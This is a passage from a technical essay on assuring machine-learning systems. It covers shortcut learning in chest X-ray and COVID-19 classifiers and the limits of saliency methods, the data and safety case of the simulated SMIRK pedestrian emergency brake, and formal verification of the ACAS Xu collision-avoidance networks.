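Pooling did not obviously do harm in Indiana, where the pooled classifier had the best score of the three. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for that score is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the combined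 set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

### COVID-19 classifiers with a nearly perfect shortcut

Early in the pandemic, many developers took all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all their images of healthy people and patients with other illnesses from another. Any feature that distinguished the collections therefore also distinguished the diagnoses. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers to see what they had learned.

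DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 112,120 NIH X-rays with 408 images from scientific publications and websites. Their second, which they expected to be safer, took both kinds of patient from the Valencia region of Spain. They report that the classifier trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the other. The Valencia classifier scored 0.995 and 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5, so the first classifier lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%.

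The team tested other explanations for the gap. Using simpler models did not close it, and neither did counting a Valencia patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image.

Ordinary testing can't catch this kind of failure if the test images share the shortcut. *SpurBreast* (2025), a study of breast MRI, arranged the training data so that the scanner's magnetic field strength predicted the diagnosis. Accuracy was close to 100% on validation images with the same pattern and about 50% on test images without it.

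### How attribution methods work

A fall in accuracy at a second hospital doesn't show which shortcut caused it. Engineers look for the shortcut with attribution methods, which score how much each part of an image contributed to one output.

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This can mislead when the model is already certain, because small changes then have almost no effect. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which deals with the problem by starting from a different image:

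1. Pick a reference image x′, in this case an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19.
2. Blend it with the image x under examination, in a random proportion α.
3. For each pixel, measure the gradient of the output f at the blended image and multiply it by the difference between x and x′ at that pixel.
4. Repeat with many references and proportions, and take the average.

As a formula, the score of pixel i is

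φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

The scores add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the reference images.

Grad-CAM works on larger areas. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces many small grids, often 7 × 7, each showing where the network detected a pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the picture. Zech and colleagues used a similar method on their network for identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. The results highlighted the metal tokens that radiographers place in the corner of an image to mark left and right. But on average, about 36 of the 49 grid squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the tokens would not have hidden the hospital.

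SHAP comes from game theory. It adds the features of an input one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The features can be pixels, patches of an image or columns in a table. With many features there are too many orders to try, so the software estimates the average from a sample.

DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm. To test whether such features affected predictions, the team swapped the markers between two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the patient without it rose from about one in a million to about one in two. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, only about four in a thousand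 swaps had a larger effect. Swapping the markers also lowered the other patient's probability, but only from almost 100% to 98.7%.

The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also often added or removed markers. The classifiers had probably learned some real signs of disease alongside the shortcuts.

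Even the scores from the second dataset may be too high, because the patients' position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets and a classifier could use it as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19.

### When explanations miss the shortcut

In these cases, the researchers had good reason to suspect a shortcut and knew roughly where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when nobody suspects one. They planted shortcuts in images of hands, knees and dogs. For example, they pasted a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, trained a model and confirmed that it relied on the tag.

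Four attribution methods highlighted the tag in images that contained it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their maps for hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against a map that marked only the tag. But an engineer who inspects only untagged X-rays may see nothing odd, because the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't there.

The methods also raised false alarms. When the team gave tagged images to a model that did not rely on the tag, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. None of the methods reliably detected the shortcut when it was a slight blur in the background.

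Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts gave the defective classifiers a median rating of 3 out of 5 with each type of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made them a little more wary, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV gave a median of 2. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "hospital tag", so the user has to think of the concept first.

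*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues' figures give this limited support. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps for the defective model that only weakly resembled those for the sound one. But a hospital engineer normally has one model and no sound version to compare it with.

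*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses the problem of looking at too few images by combining many saliency maps into a summary of which kinds of object or region matter. In tests on everyday photographs, the method found shortcuts that were present in only a small share of the images. It would not solve a problem that *Mask of Truth* describes for photographs of the eye, where a map can look reassuring because it highlights the right region, even though the model may be using the wrong feature of that region.

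SHAP can mislead when features vary together. For example, suppose half of a set of X-rays come from a hospital whose images all have a marker and a dark border, and the other half have neither. A classifier gives 8 points for the marker and ignores the border. Its average score is 4, so for an image with both features, SHAP divides the 4-point difference among the features.

One version of SHAP fills in missing features from images that match the features already added. Every image with the border also has the marker, so adding the border first raises the expected score from 4 to 8, just as adding the marker first does. This version therefore gives each feature 2 points, although the classifier ignores the border.

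Another version fills in missing features at random. It correctly gives all 4 points to the marker, but only by running the classifier on images with a border and no marker, which don't exist in the data. A real network's output for such images could be almost anything. Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray nearly always vary together, so engineers can't avoid choosing between the two versions.

### Would a readable model be safer?

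Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend readable models as the only safe source of trustworthy explanations for now. Their argument is strongest when the data is a table of named measurements, because a doctor who sees a decision tree branch on "portable scanner" can spot the mistake at once.

Readable models are harder to use on X-rays because the pixels first have to be turned into named measurements such as "fluid at the base of the left lung". Usually a neural network does this, and it may rely on shortcuts of its own. A readable model also learns from the same biased data. When DeGrave and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, to features from a neural network, it generalised no better. And if two inputs vary together, even a linear model can divide the weight between them in many ways that fit almost equally well.

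DeGrave and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion and want explanations to be a condition for clinical use. The two positions are easier to reconcile if engineers use the maps only to suggest possible shortcuts to test. The marker swap was convincing because it measured the effect of changing the image, and it would have been just as convincing if a radiologist had suggested it. Maps that show no sign of shortcuts are only weak evidence that a model doesn't use any.

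### When a second hospital makes the classifier worse

If a classifier fails at another hospital, an obvious remedy is to add that hospital's images to the training data. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public X-ray collections and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. They trained one classifier on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one, then tested both classifiers on new images from the two hospitals.

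They divided the test images into four groups, patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy for the group where it was lowest. Adding the second hospital's data lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When they kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%. The test favoured extra data, since the new images came from one of the two test hospitals.

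The reason is the same difference in disease rates that inflated the pooled score in 2018. Suppose 10% of patients at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 2% at hospital B. Within either hospital, knowing where an image came from doesn't help predict who is ill. In the combined data, an image from A is five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from B.

Suppose a patient has a shadow on the lung that is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds of pneumonia are 1/9 × 10 at hospital A, a probability of about 53%, and 1/49 × 10 at hospital B, about 17%. With a cut-off at 50%, the classifier would report pneumonia at A but not at B, although the lungs look identical. These probabilities are correct as long as the disease rates stay the same, but the classifier will miss more patients with pneumonia at B and raise more false alarms for healthy patients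 at A. At a third hospital whose images resemble B's, it will apply B's low rate and underestimate the probability of pneumonia if the true rate is higher.

Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases that got worse. Accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on their hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others. Information about the hospital is present throughout the image. From a central square of only 8 × 8 pixels, a network could tell with 99.6% accuracy which of two pairs of hospitals an X-ray came from.

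Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts, which are relatively easy to recognise, but seldom with pneumonia. The classifiers were also poor to begin with. Their median accuracy in the worst group was 36% for enlarged hearts and 16% for pneumonia, so these results don't show how a good clinical product would behave.

Some of the loss may also have a simpler cause: adding a hospital with few sick patients makes disease rarer in the training data. A classifier with a fixed cut-off will then report disease less often everywhere. For most diseases, the results were worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the first.

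*Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, a study of lung cancer slides, shows the mechanism more clearly. The researchers added slides from a new medical centre, but only for one of the two cancer types. At that centre, errors on the added type almost disappeared, while errors on the other type increased. This happened with all three network designs they tried.

### Balancing the data

The standard remedy is to balance the data so that each hospital has the same disease rate. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images of healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. If hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 images, with disease rates of 10% and 2%, B has 200 images of sick patients and 9,800 of healthy ones. To raise B's rate to 10%, the developers must discard 8,000 of the healthy images, leaving 1,800.

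Balancing improved the classifier in 45 of the 47 cases in which adding the second hospital's data had made it worse. In 33 of the 47, the balanced classifier also beat the one trained on a single hospital. In the other 14, the developers would have done better to leave out the second hospital's data. But balancing made the classifier worse in 26 of the 61 cases in which the extra data had helped, probably because it discards so many images.

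Balancing can hurt even when no data is lost. With the size of the training set held constant, 16% of the balanced classifiers were still worse than their single-hospital counterparts. Balancing removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but a link can remain among images that look alike. For example, a hazy patch might come from fluid in the lung or the way one hospital's scanner renders tissue. Guessing the hospital still helps the classifier interpret the patch, but it will sometimes guess wrong. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and information about the hospital was also least clear in the classifiers for that condition.

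### What newer models and methods have changed

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found a similar problem in transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks of the earlier studies. In each of the three models tested, a component concentrated on annotations instead of the lungs in 62% to 88% of 200 chest X-rays. This doesn't prove that the diagnoses depend on the annotations, but the similarity to the earlier results is a reason for concern.

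A higher score on outside data also doesn't prove that a model is free of shortcuts. In *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026), some models did much better on an outside collection than on NIH images like those they had trained on. The researchers suggest differences in disease rates and image quality as possible reasons. They also found that no pre-training method was best on every dataset.

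The remedies for shortcuts have improved more than the networks have. *SpurCon* (2026) gives rare groups extra weight instead of discarding images, and uses a few labelled examples to estimate which images contain a shortcut. It reports the best worst-group accuracy among the methods it compares. On skin images, one baseline had a higher average accuracy than SpurCon but got every case in its worst group wrong.

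Engineers can also add images from other hospitals without their diagnoses. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers first trained a network on unlabelled X-rays from several hospitals, then trained a simple pneumonia classifier on labelled images from one. This raised the AUROC at other hospitals by about 0.095. Part of the reason may be that unlabelled images can't directly teach a model that one hospital has more disease. Training the network to also discard information about which hospital an image came from did not reliably increase the gain.

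*RoentMod* retrained a classifier with artificially altered versions of real X-rays. If an alteration changes the disease but leaves traces of the hospital intact, those traces no longer predict the diagnosis. The AUROC rose by between 3% and 19% on two collections, one that had supplied the original training images and one that had supplied data for the image generator. On a Spanish collection the classifier had not seen, models trained on far more real patients did better than the retrained classifier.

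### Remove the shortcut, add hospitals or limit use

| Response | Suits a case where | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shortcut and retrain | The shortcut is known and easy to edit out | Other traces of the hospital remain |
| Add hospitals | Each one can supply patients with and without the disease | Different disease rates create a new shortcut |
| Limit use to validated hospitals | Staff can test every department and type of patient | The shortcut stays in the model |

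If the shortcut is a printed arrow, developers can easily remove it and check the result with a swap test. Removal works poorly for differences between hospitals, which Compton and colleagues could detect in a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. The retrained model also needs new tests and possibly new regulatory approval.

When adding hospitals works, the classifier can serve more patients. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. This prevents the worst shortcuts, but the rates of positive cases can still differ between hospitals. Developers should therefore keep the single-hospital model until they have compared it with the new one in all four groups.

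Limiting use to validated hospitals restricts the ODD, and this is easier to enforce than a ban on driving in heavy rain because the hospital knows where it has installed the software. The fallback is a radiologist reading the X-ray unaided. But conditions also vary within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken with portable scanners on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a classifier could use the department as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

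A classifier's validated average score can also hide poor performance on the patients who matter most. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites earlier work in which a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The patients without drains are the ones who may still need treatment. A hospital that checked only the overall score could approve the classifier and then use it in the emergency department, where it would be weakest.

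Validation can also go out of date. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 classifier with an AUROC of 0.76 on its original test images. It scored 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost eleven months further into the pandemic. Restricting the classifier to that institution would not have prevented the decline, so the hospital would have to repeat the validation at intervals, with enough sick patients each time to detect a change.

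## A pedestrian emergency brake: a small domain and the dataset that covers it

The developers of the chest X-ray classifiers mostly had to use images hospitals had already collected. A team that can generate its own data can describe the operating domain first and then produce images to cover it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. They published its complete safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The software is also public, and Socha, Borg and Henriksson offer it to other researchers in *SMIRK* for work on testing and requirements.

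SMIRK assists a human driver and can only brake. A radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time to a collision. When this falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds a pedestrian and two further checks agree, the car brakes at full force.

### A domain with one pedestrian and no traffic

| | Inside the ODD | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Single-lane asphalt in open country, with clear markings | Towns, unmarked roads |
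| Car | Up to 70 km/h, headlights off | Higher speeds |
| Traffic | None | Any other vehicle |
| Pedestrians | At most one, upright, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h | Groups, people sitting or lying on the road, sudden changes of direction |
| Conditions | Clear day, sun overhead, clean sensors | Rain, fog, low sun, night, dirt |

Borg and colleagues kept the domain this small so that they could produce a complete safety case, but a real car with these limits would have to switch the function off whenever another vehicle came into view.

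### From the domain to the data

The team started from two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver can't counteract. The team rated the severity of this second hazard as high, which seems cautious for an empty road, where nobody can run into the back of the car.

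They then required that, within 80 m, the AI component find at least 93% of pedestrians and make no more than one false detection per thousand images. The distance fits the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in that time.

The team derived four groups of data requirements from the hazards and from all the limits except those on processing speed and on misses in consecutive images. The data must be relevant, so every image shows a road in the ODD from the car's camera position. They must be complete, with every type of pedestrian in the ODD, every upright angle, all paces up to 15 km/h and distances from 10 to 100 m. They must be balanced by sex and age. They must also be accurate, so the box that marks a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. A matrix links each data requirement to the hazards or limits it addresses.

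The list of pedestrian types came from the simulator's catalogue, which has eight suitable figures. All the children among them are boys and all the road workers are men, so the simulator partly determined the domain.

For each figure, the team scripted 560 crossings (four speeds, seven angles, ten distances and two sides of the road) and 56 walks along the road (four speeds, seven positions and two directions). This gives 616 scenarios per figure and 4,928 for all eight figures. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which stand in for objects that should not trigger the brake.

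Borg and colleagues trained the network on only three figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. They used two more for internal tests and reserved a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker for the final verification, which separate engineers carried out. The network therefore couldn't pass by recognising a figure from its training. But its training data included no children or construction workers, although the full dataset contains both.

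### The detector and the check on its inputs

The detector is YOLOv5s, a standard network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. The team accepts boxes that score at least 0.448. In tests, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A badly drawn box around a child therefore counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right.

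An autoencoder then checks whether the detected object is OOD. It compresses the image by about 97% and rebuilds it. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it should rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake.

At first, Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, when the car leaves its ODD, but a cone on the road changed the total reconstruction error too little. They now give it only the area around the detected object, so the check tests the object more than the conditions. The check is unreliable at close range, so they switch it off below 10 m. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later images.

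### A construction worker who looked unfamiliar

Without the OOD check, the detector exceeded its limit on false detections, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. With the check, it met the limit, and SMIRK rejected every pyramid and cube. The check removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 m but also made SMIRK miss 2,762 more pedestrians.

| Verification images | Missed without the check | Missed with the check |
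|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Boy | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Anyone within 50 m | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| Anyone at the edge of the image | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

The boy has the highest miss rate of the three figures, but he is more than 80 m away in 93% of the images in which SMIRK missed him. At that distance he covers only a few pixels and the limits don't apply. The construction worker is a more serious problem because he accounts for 92% of the misses that the check added, and all the added misses were within 50 m of the car.

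The ODD explicitly includes road workers. The detector had not been trained on any, yet it detected the worker almost every time. The autoencoder then rejected him, probably because his clothes were unlike those of the three training figures. He is an OOD input inside the ODD, like the rare traffic sign in the shuttle example. Borg and colleagues report these results under "male pedestrians", so a reader could mistake them for a difference between men and women. Their log of known errors covers distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the close-range problem, but not the worker.

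The check also affects a requirement on consecutive images. The specification requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses a pedestrian at most once. The test report uses a looser limit of 97%. The check lowered the share of sequences with at most one miss from 99.9% to 97.7%, which meets the looser limit but not the original one.

The team also tested the whole system in simulated drives. They varied six properties, such as the pedestrian's appearance, the crossing angle and the car's speed. Of the 2,430 possible combinations, they chose 25 that were meant to include every pair of values. But six appearances and five angles make 30 pairs, and the 25 drives contain only 21 of them. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in every drive, but in two it still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 m away.

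Four of the 25 drives featured the construction worker, and the team repeated each with small random changes, making eight tests. If SMIRK failed to respond to him in 4% of encounters, it would still pass all eight nearly three quarters of the time.

### What a smaller domain saves

Suppose five conditions, such as light, weather and road type, each have four values. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and 100 images of each makes 102,400. If the designers restrict the ODD to one value for two of the conditions, 4³ = 64 combinations remain, which need 6,400 images, a sixteenth as many.

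SMIRK's restrictions kept its dataset much smaller. Covering four kinds of light and three kinds of weather would multiply its 4,928 pedestrian scenarios by 12, to about 59,000, and increase its data from 185 GB to more than 2 TB. Allowing a second pedestrian would add far more scenarios, because any of the 4,928 could then occur together with any other, which makes about 12 million pairs.

Designers can reduce these numbers by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. With five conditions of four values each, 16 well-chosen combinations contain every pair, so 1,600 images would be enough. This smaller dataset could miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a dark coat at dusk in rain.

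On real roads, the count is much less useful. If three independent conditions each occur in 5% of driving, all three occur together in one image out of 8,000, so a team collecting at random would need about 800,000 images to get 100 examples. Those 100 might also come from a single ten-second video and be nearly identical.

Many conditions are also continuous. SMIRK's scenarios start at distances of 10 m, 20 m and so on, but a real pedestrian may step out at any distance in between. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, suggest estimating how densely the training data cover each part of a range and designing stress tests for the gaps. They work with industrial sensor readings, which have far fewer dimensions than images. Counting the conditions covered also misses any that nobody listed.

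### Why each improvement needs more data than the last

In many learning tasks, error falls with the size of the dataset roughly as a power law:

error = a × n⁻ᵇ

Here n is the number of training examples, and a and b depend on the task and the model. To halve the error, a team must multiply n by 2 to the power 1/b, which is about ten if b is 0.3. At that rate, a model with an error of 8% after 10,000 images would need about 100,000 to reach 4% and about a million to reach 2%.

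| Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 0.3 | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |

These exponents are examples, but a team can estimate its own by training on different amounts of its data. If the error is 8% with 10,000 images and 6.5% with 20,000, the exponent b is log(8/6.5) / log 2, or about 0.3. The estimate becomes less reliable the further the team extrapolates, and wrong labels or a poor camera can stop the improvement.

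Targeted collection can do better because the error in a rare condition often still falls quickly as images are added. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 training images show rain, and that the error is 20% in rain and 2% otherwise. If rain also makes up 5% of real use, the overall error is 2.9%. Assuming a power law with an exponent of 0.3, halving the error in rain takes about 4,500 more rainy images, which would require about 90,000 images if collected at random. Adding 4,500 rainy images lowers the overall error to 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for 4,500 images of all kinds.

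This assumes that images of one condition neither help nor harm performance in another, but adding data sometimes made the chest X-ray classifiers less accurate. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA, describes a tool called Slice Tuner that tracks a separate learning curve for each part of the data. When one curve flattens, the tool moves on to another part.

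### How MLEAP judges a dataset

The consortium consists of Airbus Protect, the French metrology institute LNE and the software company Numalis. It uses EASA's definitions, under which a dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed as they are in real use. These two aims conflict. In the rain example, targeted collection raises the share of rainy images from 5% to about 35%, which helps the model learn about rain but makes rain more common in the dataset than in real use.

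To check completeness, the consortium looked for combinations of labels with too few examples. The method starts with general groups and adds one label at a time until a group falls below a chosen minimum. In recordings of air traffic control, it found too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. It would also have shown that SMIRK's training images included no children or construction workers. Dividing a complete dataset can leave the training set incomplete, so a team needs to check that set separately.

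The method needs labels for every property that matters, and photographs often lack them. For pictures of aircraft damage, the consortium used principal component analysis to reduce each picture to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation among the pictures as possible. Engineers can plot these as points and look for gaps. The training set had only 28 photographs of lightning strikes, and their points were scattered thinly over a wide area. After the consortium added altered copies, the points covered the area much more evenly, which suggests better completeness. But adding altered copies of the dent pictures changed the pattern of their points, which may have made that set less representative. Altered copies also can't show a type of strike that is missing from the 28 originals.

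To judge whether the data were representative, the consortium compared them with outside statistics. About half of the controllers' recordings were of women, although only about 20% of air traffic controllers are women. The consortium rated this inadequate, but a developer might want the higher share so that the system learns women's voices well. Borg and colleagues made a similar choice. They based their mix of pedestrians on Swedish traffic deaths, then raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5% to reduce the risk of bias.

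Often there are no such statistics. The consortium could not find out how common each accent is among pilots, so it could not judge whether the recordings reflected that mix. It considers the field immature and found no method that was sufficient alone. It recommends combining several, using some before training, based on the ODD, and others afterwards, based on the model's errors. As a first step, it suggests that designers document which methods they chose and why.

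### Simulated images and real roads

Synthetic data solve several of these problems. A simulator can produce rare combinations on demand and mark each pedestrian's exact position without putting anyone at risk. The MLEAP Consortium accepts such data where real recordings would be too expensive, but warns that they never match the complexity of real settings. Developers have to show that the simulation is accurate enough for their ODD.

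The weakest part of SMIRK's dataset is the images without pedestrians. A camera on a real road records signposts, animals and shadows without anyone planning it, whereas the simulator shows only what someone has scripted, against a background that hardly changes apart from moving clouds. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders before the detector could tell people from simple shapes, so its success against cubes and pyramids is weak evidence that it would ignore deer or rubbish bins. The radar is also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes.

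A safety case built on such data can be criticised for providing little evidence about real roads. Borg and colleagues accept that they have not systematically analysed how their argument would carry over, and they state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They reply that companies took part throughout and paid half the cost, which suggests that the work is relevant to industry, and that developers increasingly combine synthetic and real images. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car and the work on data and deployment to change most.

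This is a reasonable defence of SMIRK as a worked example of how to build a safety case, but it doesn't apply to the measured error rates, which depend on the data and the simulated deployment. The team recommends comparing simulated results with controlled real-world tests. In earlier work, some of its members ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

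## Aircraft collision avoidance: using a neural network only where it is verified

Borg and colleagues could only measure how often SMIRK's detector erred, because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible picture of a road. Engineers do have a list of the right answers for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but it takes up too much memory. Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It bases the choice on seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

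Specialists calculated a penalty score for each advisory in advance for a grid of situations and stored the results in lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables for horizontal manoeuvres, each covering about 90 million situations and taking up 944 MB. By comparison, a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

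Researchers therefore proposed replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of time until loss of separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and has about 13,300 adjustable values, so all 45 fit into about 2.4 MB.

The networks only approximate the tables, and they are least accurate when the aircraft must turn, which is when accuracy matters most. Boniol and colleagues found that five networks gave the same advisory as the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations listed as clear of conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of those listed as requiring a turn.

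### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves a statement about a network's output for every input in a region, including all the inputs between the ones that anybody has tested. Take a tiny network with one input x and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, and that engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick tool bounds each of y's two terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the tool can conclude only that y lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough for the proof. But the two terms can't both be positive. If the tool splits the region at x = 0, one term is zero in each half, so y is at most 1, which is below the 1.5 limit.

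The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each network has 300 of them, so a tool that split every node into these two cases could face 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool of the same name that avoids most of these splits. The tool searches for an input that would violate the statement. It lets nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node only after repeated repairs. If the search ends without finding a violation, the statement is true for the whole region.

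Katz and colleagues proved two statements for 42 of the networks, both ruling out "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. One took about eight hours to prove and the other about three and a half. An 11-hour search on another network found an input where the network contradicted the table, and the team planned to fix this by retraining. A third statement was false for 35 networks, but the team judged their behaviour acceptable.

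Tools have improved considerably since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 entries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines quick bounds with splitting, much as in the tiny example, and runs on graphics processors. A university team built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent. The organisers allowed less than two minutes on average for each ACAS Xu problem. They also included an image classifier with 138 million adjustable values, although its problems concern small changes to individual images.

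Many tools' proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit may not hold on the actual hardware. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. In an aircraft, a false proof would be serious because the system would rely on the network where it should not.

### Robustness certificates

For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues found that shifting the input values by up to 0.05 could change the advisory, and proved that shifts of up to 0.025 could not. Such a proof for a single input is called a robustness certificate. Sampled tests such as those at Renault can find a harmful disturbance but can't prove that none exists.

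Lefebvre Renard and colleagues discuss networks designed to make certificates easy to compute. Designers limit how fast the outputs can change as the input changes, and the limit K is called the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a disturbance of size d can change each advisory's score by at most Kd. If the best advisory leads the next by m, the disturbance can shrink that lead by at most 2Kd, so no disturbance smaller than m/(2K) can change which advisory scores highest. With a lead of 0.6 and K = 1, this threshold, the certificate, is 0.3. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest switching to a fallback when the certificate is too small.

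For ACAS Xu, engineers can check the network better by comparing it directly with the tables than by relying on certificates. An answer with a large certificate can still be wrong, and even a perfect network has small certificates near the boundary between "weak left" and "clear of conflict", because the advisory should change there.

### A network for most boxes and tables for the rest

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built a hybrid on this comparison:

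1. Divide the input space into boxes along the grid lines of the tables.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the tables give there, and use verification tools to find those that the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Pass the box if every advisory on the network's list is also on the tables' list.
4. Store the boxes that fail, together with the parts of the tables that cover them.
5. In flight, find the box for the current situation. Use the tables if the box is in the store, and the network otherwise.

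In 87% of the boxes, the tables give only one advisory, so the network passes only if it matches them exactly. In the other boxes, the network may switch between two advisories at a slightly different place than the tables do.

Covering all speeds would take 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000, less than 1%, by fixing the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, but this does not verify the network at other speeds. A fast tool, DeepPoly, checked the boxes in about 15 minutes. Slower tools, including Reluplex, then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided. At that rate, the full set would take eight to ten months on the same equipment, though engineers could divide the work among many computers.

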